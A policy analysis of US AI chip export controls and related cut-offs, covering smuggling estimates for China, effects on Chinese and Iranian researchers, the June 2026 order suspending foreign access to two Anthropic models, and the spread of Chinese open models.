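The United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what the world added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10%. Epoch AI published these figures in October 2026, working mainly from customs records, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, so its average chip has a little over half the power of the world average.

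Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives a narrower gap, with China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46% (quoted in Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu's total probably includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, which would explain much of the difference between the counts.

These shares don't show how much of the gap the controls caused, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres. Prices are better evidence that the controls have an effect. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and buyers would not pay that premium if they could easily get the chips legally. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was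 the ban on advanced chips, not money. China is now causing some of the shortage itself, because it restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025.

### How many chips reached China anyway?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents described in indictments and press investigations and scales that total up, assuming investigators have found about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in court, and the result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which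 Epoch took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two older estimates are of similar size, but the three are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its estimate on that figure, and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's method for counting sellers. An error in the think tank's work could therefore affect all three estimates.

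Trade statistics provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues see at least $11 billion of suspect trade in the public figures for 2026, and conclude from their own supply-chain data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips if all were H100s, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. The dollar amounts are rough because customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary ones and countries' trade figures rarely match exactly.

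The narrowest count, from C4ADS (2026), is also the best documented. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company records, and lists only chips named in them.

| Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, $1.7 million |
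| C4ADS | 50 diverted shipments, 2023 to 2025 | About $13.4 million |
| Juniewicz | Servers from Malaysia, 2024–25 | About $3 billion |
| Epoch AI | All smuggling to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspect trade in public statistics, 2026 | At least $11 billion |

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and the November rule on remote access targets the rented chips.

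Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips, but about a third of China's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a description of the world's stock, but export controls are meant to limit China's.

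### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Critics argue that a shortage of chips leads Chinese developers to learn to manage with fewer. Gupta, Walker and Reddie made an early version of this case in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), citing Tencent, which had built a large model with chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) develops the argument, citing leaky enforcement, DeepSeek's strong and cheap models, and the growing value of small models that spread quickly through an economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) similarly argues that Chinese developers pursue other kinds of progress partly because of constraints on their industry.

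The gap in model quality is much smaller than the gap in chips. *US vs China*, an unsigned online dashboard, cites Stanford's AI Index 2026 for a difference of 2.7 percentage points between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The figure appears to come from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. Votes on chat answers are a poor guide to how well models handle long software tasks or cyberattacks, which interest security officials more.

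Efficiency weakens the controls but doesn't cancel them, because American companies can apply the methods that DeepSeek publishes to about seven times as much computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms improve sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the computing power would reach the same capability about thirteen months later. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the delay would be about 21 months. Both delays would be shorter if the developer's own stock of chips were growing. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it assumes that both sides know the same methods and devote the same share of their chips to one model. It suggests that even a very large advantage in hardware gives a lead of only one to two years.

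The controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chips, but these have replaced little of the missing supply so far. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

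Even Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources and that export controls will remain an important tool. It objects to relying on them alone and would add compute thresholds, limits on who can run powerful models, and checks on cloud customers.

### How much comes from restricting small research users?

All these effects concern China, and most of them depend on very large purchases. Morrison Foerster describes the rules since 2022 as a long effort to stop companies headquartered in China from getting the computing power needed for frontier models. The main security reason for applying the rules to other countries is that chips might pass through them to China.

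No published estimate separates out small research buyers outside China, but even on a generous guess their effect would be small. Suppose that a hundred universities in Vietnam, Indonesia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and similar countries each imported one server with eight H100s, and that all of the servers ended up in China. On Epoch AI's figures, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so these 800 chips would raise its stock by 0.04%. Under the January rule, Washington could approve a thousand times as many for China.

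The known smuggling cases are just as lopsided. Two cases account for about 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia now believes it has located substantially all of the company's chips, as Grunewald reports. Without Megaspeed, the Supermicro case would account for more than 80% of the total. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s, equivalent to about two H100s.

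Controls on chips for the Democratic Republic of the Congo or Sudan might also be meant to keep AI from local armies and militias, which could use it to identify faces or analyse drone footage. Older V100s and most gaming cards can do both jobs, and the chip rules don't restrict them. The controls therefore do little to prevent these uses, while a university that wants H100s for medical research still faces a presumption of denial.

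BIS already accepts small-scale use by remote access. Its rule lets a data centre serve customers from embargoed countries without a licence up to the 12 million TPP limit, but a shipment to Kinshasa has no such allowance. Some difference is fair, because a resold server is much harder to recover than a cloud account is to close. That justifies checking what happens to a machine after delivery, but refusing an established hospital or university by default needs a stronger reason.

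### Why analysts still worry about universities and small orders

The worry about Chinese universities and research institutions that buy restricted chips is more about who they are than how many chips they get. C4ADS found that most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips would be enough for a useful military project, since some dangerous models are narrow and take little computing power to train. C4ADS also believes that its figures understate the trade, because they cover only six months of government records and only the chips named in them. But if Chinese universities had bought a hundred times as many chips as its figures show, the total would still be under 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling.

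Another worry is that many small orders can add up. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced averaged about $268,000 each in value, less than the cost of an eight-H100 server at the prices Malagon and colleagues used. An official could not tell such an order from a university's by value alone. American newspapers reported in 2024 that dozens of sellers in China were trading restricted chips, many of them in small lots.

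The risk depends on how large an exemption a government allows. Under the small-order allowance that BIS rescinded in November 2026, 59 dishonest buyers could have imported 100,000 H100s in a year, each within its limit of about 1,700. If the exemption were one eight-chip server per institution, importing that many would take 12,500 buyers, each able to pass as a real university. The objection to small orders is therefore strong against the old allowance but much weaker against an exemption sized for a laboratory.

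The evidence on transit routes also differs by country. C4ADS traced the shipments it studied through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. A university in Hanoi or Kuala Lumpur now needs a licence for a single H100, while one in Delhi doesn't. The summary of the C4ADS findings mentions no African country, although the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and the Central African Republic face stricter rules than Vietnam, India or Malaysia.

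## What happened to researchers whose access was cut off?

Restricting small research buyers appears to yield little security, so the case for doing it depends heavily on how much it harms them. Three cut-offs offer some evidence of that harm. Chinese universities lost their legal supply of Nvidia's best chips in autumn 2022. Researchers in Iran cannot use many American online services, partly because of sanctions and partly because companies restrict access more than the law requires. In June 2026 a US order barred every foreign national from two of the most capable AI models for nearly three weeks.

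A sound test of the effects of the chip controls, the sanctions or the June order would compare affected researchers, before and after, with similar researchers who kept their access. Nobody seems to have published one. The evidence consists of purchase records, counts of papers, failed logins and news reports, which show what people did more clearly than what they lost.

### Chinese universities and the chip controls

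At the end of August 2022, a few weeks before the October rule, Nvidia disclosed that US officials had ordered it to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to China. *Banned US AI chips in high demand at Chinese state institutes* (2022), a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail, drew on more than a dozen Chinese government tenders from the previous two years. The buyers ranged from Tsinghua University to little-known institutes in Shandong, Henan and Chongqing, and most of the orders it describes were for a handful of A100s.

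Science|Business' *US chip embargos threaten Chinese civilian science* (2023) quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, who thought the damage to research would "certainly be significant over time".

Universities kept buying chips, but from different sellers. NDTV's *Explained* (2025), another Reuters story, covers more than 100 tenders and academic papers and reports that dozens of universities and research institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s when it was illegal to ship them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* reports a later Reuters finding that four universities had obtained Supermicro servers containing restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) adds the purposes that some buyers gave. The table lists two purchases from before the ban and five later purchases and tenders.

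| Buyer | Date | Chips | Price or stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | October 2021 | 8 A100s, in two machines | Over $400,000 |
| Jinan University | August 2022 | 8 A100s | Almost $100,000 |
| State AI institute, Hefei | June 2025 | 8 H200s (tender) | A "quantum AI model" |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | 8 A100s | Not stated |
| Air Force Medical University, Xi'an | August 2025 | 8 H200s (tender) | Language models for medicine and biosurveillance |
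| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | July 2025 to January 2026 | 4 A100s | Communications management platform |
| Shanghai Maritime University | July 2025 to January 2026 | 2 A800s and 10 RTX 4090s (tender) | Remote control of a container terminal |

The later orders are about the same size as the earlier ones and large enough for ordinary academic work. According to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters.

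Tenders show only that a university wanted a chip, not that one arrived, and they leave out departments that assumed they could not get one and changed their plans. The National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, published the same tender for 24 GPUs in May and August 2022, which Reuters took as a sign that it had not found a supplier. Chips also seem to have become a selling point. One professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that the laboratory owns eight H200s, and NDTV reports that a university's stock of high-end chips directly affects whom it can recruit.

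Some institutions rent computing power. In December 2025, for example, the cybersecurity school at Beihang University, which has a history of defence research, issued a tender for H200-level computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Despite U.S. sanctions, researchers in China can still access high-end Nvidia GPUs* cites a Telegraph report of several Chinese papers that used small numbers of H100s.

How much more a university pays on the grey market can't be worked out from individual purchases. The 56 chips in C4ADS's count cost about $30,000 each on average, across several models. Before the ban, Jinan University paid about $12,500 per A100, and Tsinghua paid about $50,000 per A100 for complete machines, so the grey-market average is a large mark-up on Jinan's price but a discount on Tsinghua's. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that chips across the whole Chinese market sell for 1.5 to 2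 times the manufacturer's price. At that rate, a fixed grant buys between half and two thirds as many chips as it would at the manufacturer's price.

### What publications show about Chinese researchers

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the reported GPU models and numbers from 13,921 papers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of chips in its largest set-up by the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Among papers involving China, 30.4% fell in the top fifth of their year for computing power, the highest share of any country in the comparison, above Canada and the United States.

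The result is hard to reconcile with a collapse in Chinese researchers' access, but it is much weaker evidence about universities than it seems. A paper "involving" China may have used chips provided by a foreign co-author or a company such as Alibaba. Papers with an industry author reported about 85% more computing power than other papers of the same year, topic and conference. Only 38.5% of the papers reported both the chip model and the number of chips. Chen and colleagues checked whether company authorship or international collaboration predicted this disclosure, but not whether country did, and a Chinese laboratory with smuggled chips has a reason to leave the model out.

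The measure also leaves out the speed of the connections between chips. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the A800, which does arithmetic as fast as an A100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The slower exchange matters a lot in a cluster of a thousand chips but very little in a machine with four. University laboratories could therefore legally buy a nearly equivalent chip until late 2023, and for them the serious restriction probably began about a year later than the date usually given.

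Chen and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of how much the lost computing power might matter. A tenfold increase in reported computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank within its topic and year. If that association were causal, which they do not claim, a laboratory's papers would rank about one point lower if it could afford only half as many chips, and about 1.8 points lower if it had four A100s instead of four H100s. Computing power explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation in citations.

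These effects are small, but they don't include researchers changing topics, which may be the larger loss. Papers are compared only with others on the same topic, so if a group gave up training language models and turned to grammar, its papers would be ranked against other grammar papers and the change would not appear.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research moved toward methods that save computing power, relative to American research, after the October 2022 rule. The study searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) and for methods that adapt a large model by changing only a few of its parameters. It then compared the gap between the numbers of Chinese and American contributions in each quarter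 with the gap in the third quarter of 2022, just before the rule.

The timing fits both the controls and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a worldwide rush into work on large models. Jin and colleagues' formula uses raw counts, without dividing by each country's total output. They also report that China's AI publications were growing much faster than America's, so the gap could widen in almost any topic. The preprint data begin only three quarters before the rule, too late to show an earlier trend.

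Their second test covers the five weeks around each of four US policy events, including the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023. The measure is forks, the copies developers make of a code repository to work on it. Forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week among developers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference is about one extra fork per repository every eight weeks.

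Jin and colleagues inferred the developers' location from the time of day, assigning activity up to 17:59 to China and later activity to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as they are in GitHub's public event records, the Chinese group also includes most of the working day in India, Africa and Europe, and the morning in New York. The test is therefore weak evidence about Chinese developers and no evidence about academics in particular.

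### Universities, companies and the missing study

Chinese academics complain of a shortage of computing power, but usually by comparison with companies, and American academics could have made the same complaint about OpenAI or Google. He Lianghua, a deputy dean of computer science at Tongji University, said in August 2023 that universities could hardly buy the computing power that large language models need, according to JW Insights' *Chinese Universities' LLM research is being held back*. The article also lists a lack of data as an obstacle.

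Chinese companies are short of chips too, though at a different scale. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (April 2026) reported outages, rationing and price rises at MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Agents, which use far more computing than chatbots, had pushed up demand while US restrictions limited supply. A university that rents chips in China competes with these firms, so the controls can make its research more expensive even if it never tries to import chips.

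No sound causal study separates the effect of the chip controls on Chinese academics from everything else that changed after 2022. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin et al., 2024) shows what such a study might look like. It examines the China Initiative, a US programme launched in November 2018 that complicated joint projects between Chinese and American researchers. Using the Scopus database of publications, it finds that the initiative lowered the average quality of the papers and co-authors of Chinese researchers with earlier American ties.

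A similar study of the chip controls could compare Chinese laboratories whose papers reported A100s before October 2022 with those that used gaming cards, or with A100 users in South Korea or India. Chen and colleagues' data cover 2020 to 2025 and record the chips for each paper. The main obstacle would be authors who stopped reporting their hardware.

### Which licences cover researchers in Iran

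The chip rules allow anything they do not list, but American sanctions on Iran prohibit most dealings unless an exemption or licence allows them. UC San Diego's *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026) tells staff that Americans may not provide services to Iran, or receive services from Iranians there, without an exemption or licence. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issues the licences. A general licence covers anyone who meets its terms, without an application, while a specific licence covers one applicant.

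Two general licences mattered most to academics. General License D-2 lets companies provide internet communication tools, which the US government presents as support for the free flow of information. General License G covered academic exchange, including student exchanges, scholarships, admissions, online courses, academic research and testing services, according to *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

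On 24 August 2026, the Treasury indefinitely suspended General License G and four other general licenses, according to OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026).

| Licence | What it allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General License D-2 and § 560.540 | Services, software and hardware for internet communication | Apparently in force |
| General License G | Academic exchanges and certain educational services | Suspended |
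| § 560.544 | Certain educational activities by Americans in third countries | Suspended |
| § 560.554 | Services related to conferences in the United States or third countries | Suspended |
| § 560.550 | Personal, non-commercial transfers of money | Suspended |
| General License F | Services for sports exchanges | Suspended |

Institutions had until 8 September to wind down existing activities, and on that day OFAC (2026) announced more suspensions. UC San Diego's page, updated on 9 September, lists both General License G and the communications rule but marks only the license as suspended, which suggests that the internet permission remained in effect.

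In *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026), the University of California told its campuses to stop the affected activities by the same date. UC San Diego now requires a licence review before its staff collaborate with anyone in Iran, admit a student who lives there without a US visa, or let an Iranian resident join an online event. It also requires a review for anyone taking an online course from inside Iran. OFAC may take up to a year to decide on a specific licence and may refuse it. A professor partway through writing a paper with a colleague in Iran would probably have to finish it alone.

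### Services that exclude Iran anyway

Many companies had shut Iranians out long before August. For *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026), Jafarbeklou tried a range of services from Tehran over ordinary home connections in December 2025. Google's Gemini returned a message that the country was not supported, its research assistant NotebookLM refused access, and Docker, which distributes ready-made software environments, refused the connection. Google Cloud and the code-hosting site GitLab also block Iranian addresses. OpenAI's site may load, but it does not accept Iranian telephone numbers for registration, so a researcher who hides their location still cannot open an account. Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, shows an error page.

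*International Sanctions, Local Restrictions Widen Iran's Digital Divide* (Vakili, 2025) gives a longer list that includes Coursera's online courses and the engineering software company MathWorks. Vakili works for a Tehran trade association that campaigns on the subject, and Jafarbeklou is an international law researcher in Iran, so neither is a neutral observer. But both lists include Google Cloud, OpenAI and Docker.

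Over-compliance, which Jafarbeklou considers the main cause of the exclusions, probably explains only some of them. General License D-2 covers communication tools, so a messaging service that turns Iranians away is refusing business that the law allows. Renting eight GPUs to a laboratory in Tehran to train a medical model is hard to describe as communication, so a provider that refuses is probably obeying the law. Tools such as Docker and Gemini fall somewhere between the two, and this uncertainty gives companies a reason to stay away. General License G allowed at least some online courses until it was suspended in August 2026, so a block on those courses by Coursera went further than the law required before then but is ordinary compliance now.

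### Over-compliance as a calculation

A company that considers serving one more Iranian user gains some amount *g* and spends *c* on checking that the user and the use fall within a licence. If the check fails it may face a penalty *F*, with probability *p*. Serving the user pays only if

*g* > *c* + *p* × *F*.

Suppose a free account is worth $5 a year to the company, the check costs $3, and the penalty is $300,000, roughly the maximum civil fine for one violation. The company should serve the user only if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 150,000. For a subscriber who pays $240 a year, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 1,300. But few Iranians can become paying subscribers, because Iranian banks have no connection to SWIFT, the network that carries international payment messages. The same barrier stops researchers from paying journal charges and conference fees abroad.

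The amounts are illustrative, but the inequality shows why a permissive licence changes so little. A licence lowers *p* without raising *g*, and a company still has to pay *c* to find out whether the licence applies. Jafarbeklou proposes that OFAC send large technology firms letters guaranteeing that it will not punish them for giving Iranians free scientific tools. Such a letter would help most if it covered every Iranian user of a given tool, because the company could then skip the individual check. If the company still had to check each user's identity, the check might cost more than a free account was worth.

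The inequality also shows that the company's decision does not account for the researcher's loss. A company that wrongly turns a student away faces no penalty.

Some Iranian researchers disguise their location with virtual private networks and third-party domain-name services, which route traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere. Jafarbeklou warns that unverified services like these expose users' data and unpublished research to theft and surveillance. Other researchers use outdated software that runs offline.

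American policy is only one cause of their isolation. Vakili also blames Iranian censorship, and Jafarbeklou describes a wartime connectivity blackout in 2026 that lasted more than 70 days and halted all scientific communication. Neither measures the papers, degrees or projects lost, and the blackout would make it very hard to separate out the effect of the August suspensions.

There is little evidence from milder cases. UC San Diego says that Duo, a service for secure logins, is unavailable in Iran "and other comprehensively sanctioned countries", so a visiting student who goes home to one of them may be unable to log in to the university's systems. Nobody appears to have published tests like Jafarbeklou's for access from Kinshasa, Khartoum or Nairobi.

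Iran is a poor comparison for those cities. American companies are generally allowed to serve the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which makes *p* much smaller there. But *g* is small too, so over-compliance against Congolese or Kenyan researchers is plausible. The Iranian case does not show whether it happens or how often.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Both products use the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a limited group of users Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Officials were concerned about a possible way to get around Fable 5's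 safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The government never published the order, so its legal basis can only be inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has fairly regularly used these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to stop semiconductor sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

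If Just Security is right, the wording of the Act may also explain how BIS could control the use of a model that stayed on American servers, even though it treats remote use as a service. The power behind "is informed" letters covers activities connected with such weapons, even if nothing crosses a border.

The June order controlled models, not chips, so none of the limits on computing power applied. A university in Nairobi lost access to Fable 5 whether or not it had its own H100s. The chip and cloud rules depend on where an organisation has its headquarters, so they treat a Kenyan doctoral student in Boston as part of an American university. The June order barred that student but not an American visiting Nairobi.

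Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left others, including Claude Opus 4.8, running. A cloud company knows its customers' billing addresses but seldom their nationality, and many people reached Fable 5 through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig points out that an order of this kind also covers automated requests from tools that customers have built on a model. Complying without a full shutdown would have required checking the nationality of the people behind every such tool, including Americans, who would have had to prove their citizenship. The calculation that leads companies to drop Iran led Anthropic to drop everyone, because it could not identify the forbidden users cheaply enough to drop only them.

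American organisations regained access first. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline. According to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, and Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

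No survey records what researchers abroad did in those 19 days. They could still use Opus 4.8, open-weight models or other companies' systems, although OpenAI was also limiting its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Switching was probably a nuisance for people who used Fable 5 to write code. It would have been worse for a group halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 itself, which could only wait, without knowing for how long, because the rest of its data would otherwise have come from a different model. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and took the episode as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

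### Who paid, for how long, and what they used instead

| | Chip controls, China | Sanctions, Iran | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers lost | Legal purchase of A100s, H100s and later chips | Many cloud, coding and AI services; since August 2026, most academic exchange with Americans | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Basis for exclusion | Destination and headquarters | Location and ordinary residence | Nationality |
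| Who bore the cost | Chinese buyers, mainly through higher prices | Iranian researchers and their foreign colleagues | Every customer, Americans included, and Anthropic |
| How long | Since autumn 2022, partly eased in January 2026 | Years, and tighter since August 2026 | 19 days |
| What people used instead | Grey-market, rented and older chips | Disguised connections and offline software | Probably older Claude models and rival systems |

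The shortest cut-off was the one that hurt American customers and a powerful American company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to negotiate. Iranian academics have no comparable ally, because companies lose almost nothing by excluding them. These cases suggest that cut-offs end sooner when they hurt powerful companies, but three cases are too few to establish this. The June order may instead have ended quickly because it concerned a specific problem that Anthropic could promise to work on.

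Chinese academics had the best substitutes. A smuggled H200 computes as fast as a legal one, so a university with money and a willing reseller kept most of its computing capability, at some cost to its budget. The controls presumably hurt departments without money or a reseller most, and those departments are also the least likely to appear in tenders or conference papers. Iranian researchers have much worse substitutes, since a disguised connection may still fail at registration and can expose the work sent over it.

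These workarounds also make the researchers harder for providers and regulators to monitor. An Iranian student using a virtual private network looks to the provider like a customer in another country. C4ADS found restricted chips in large university orders that covered many products and sellers, which made the chips harder for American regulators to detect.

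## Do the controls push researchers toward Chinese providers?

Researchers who lose American chips or services can go without, disguise where they are, or find another supplier, most likely a Chinese one. Huawei makes AI chips, and both Huawei and Alibaba rent out computing time on their clouds. Several Chinese companies also publish finished models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Kimi, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. Huawei has exported very few AI chips, and almost nobody has measured how researchers abroad use Chinese clouds. But Chinese models have spread widely, including among American companies that the chip controls do not restrict.

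### Huawei's chips

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI network would be built mainly on 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that this would have been the first Ascend deployment outside China, and that Malaysia was playing down the connection within days. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, later said the government had retreated from the plan. In July Huawei offered an older chip, the Ascend 910B, to possible buyers in Saudi Arabia, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. According to Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market*, Huawei was offering chips in the low thousands, nobody had signed a deal, and interest in the Emirates was limited.

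The Gulf states had a good reason to buy from Huawei. They had needed US licences for AI chips since 2023, and Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that Washington had still not approved shipments for billions of dollars of deals announced that May. If long waits for licences drove buyers to Huawei, the effect should have appeared first in the Gulf.

American policy also discouraged researchers from switching to Chinese providers. TrendForce reports that in May 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break its export controls, because Huawei depends on American tools to make them. The government later reworded the warning as a notice about risk, but a university that also buys American equipment might still have preferred to avoid the chips.

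IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a plan to make about 600,000 of the newer 910C chips that year, roughly twice the 2025 output. Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, gives a 2026 target of about 750,000 AI chips. The orders Capacity reports came from Chinese companies. Confirmed large sales outside China are hard to find for either year, and sales to foreign universities are even harder to find.

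### Chinese clouds

Many researchers abroad could rent from the Chinese cloud regions counted in the Oxford census, but figures on foreign academics' use of Alibaba Cloud or Huawei Cloud are hard to find. According to a Brookings essay on open AI in Africa, Huawei announced in 2023 that it would invest $430 million in AI infrastructure on the continent over five years. That averages $86 million a year, enough to buy about 250 servers with eight H100s each, based on Malagon and colleagues' figures, though much of the money will presumably go to buildings, networks and power.

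The US rules also make Chinese clouds less useful for large-scale training. Under the headquarters test, an Alibaba data centre in Jakarta needs a licence, while a qualifying American company's data centre there does not. A researcher in Indonesia who wants the best chips is therefore more likely to find them at the American company. A researcher fine-tuning a small model on older chips might well choose a provider on price.

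Researchers can use a Chinese model without using a Chinese cloud. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many people use Chinese models through hosting companies such as Featherless and OpenRouter, which keep users' data in the United States. A laboratory in Nairobi could do the same, and an American company would still know who its customer was.

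### Chinese models

The most widely quoted figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish and download models. Its summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen (models made by modifying a Qwen model), compared with 82,506 for Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, so 25% to 30% of the total dates from those months.

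A derivative is an entry on a website, and one team can publish several. For example, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan developer of language technology, lists on its Hugging Face page both a model based on Qwen 3.5 and a compressed copy of the same model. The page showed 36 downloads for its largest Qwen-based model and 869 for a smaller one. Double counting could account for Qwen's lead only if people published duplicates of Qwen far more often than of Google's models, but the number of active projects must be much lower than 151,448.

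Download counts are even less reliable. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that users had downloaded its open models more than 3 billion times in six months, while Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's figure is its own and may not measure the same thing as Hugging Face's. Automated systems that fetch a model each time they start can inflate any of these download counts. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count.

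Kimi and the other newer Chinese model families had spread much less by the start of 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* finds that Qwen dominated adoption, with a smaller contribution from DeepSeek. Size probably explains part of this. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take about 1,000 gigabytes to store at 8 bits each, while a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model takes about 14 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a single RTX 3090 gaming card, so it is the only one of the two that a small laboratory could realistically run on its own hardware.

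These numbers, from Hugging Face's spring report on community activity (Hugging Face, 2026), cover everyone who uses the website, so they cannot separate a lecturer in Kampala from a hobbyist in Ohio. There is less evidence about researchers. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints for the names of five model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that Chinese and American researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly comparable rates. They attribute this to usefulness and accessibility more than national origin. Their method misses papers that name a model only in the methods section, and they group all researchers outside China and the United States as "other". Nobody appears to have published a similar count for Kenya, Vietnam or Brazil.

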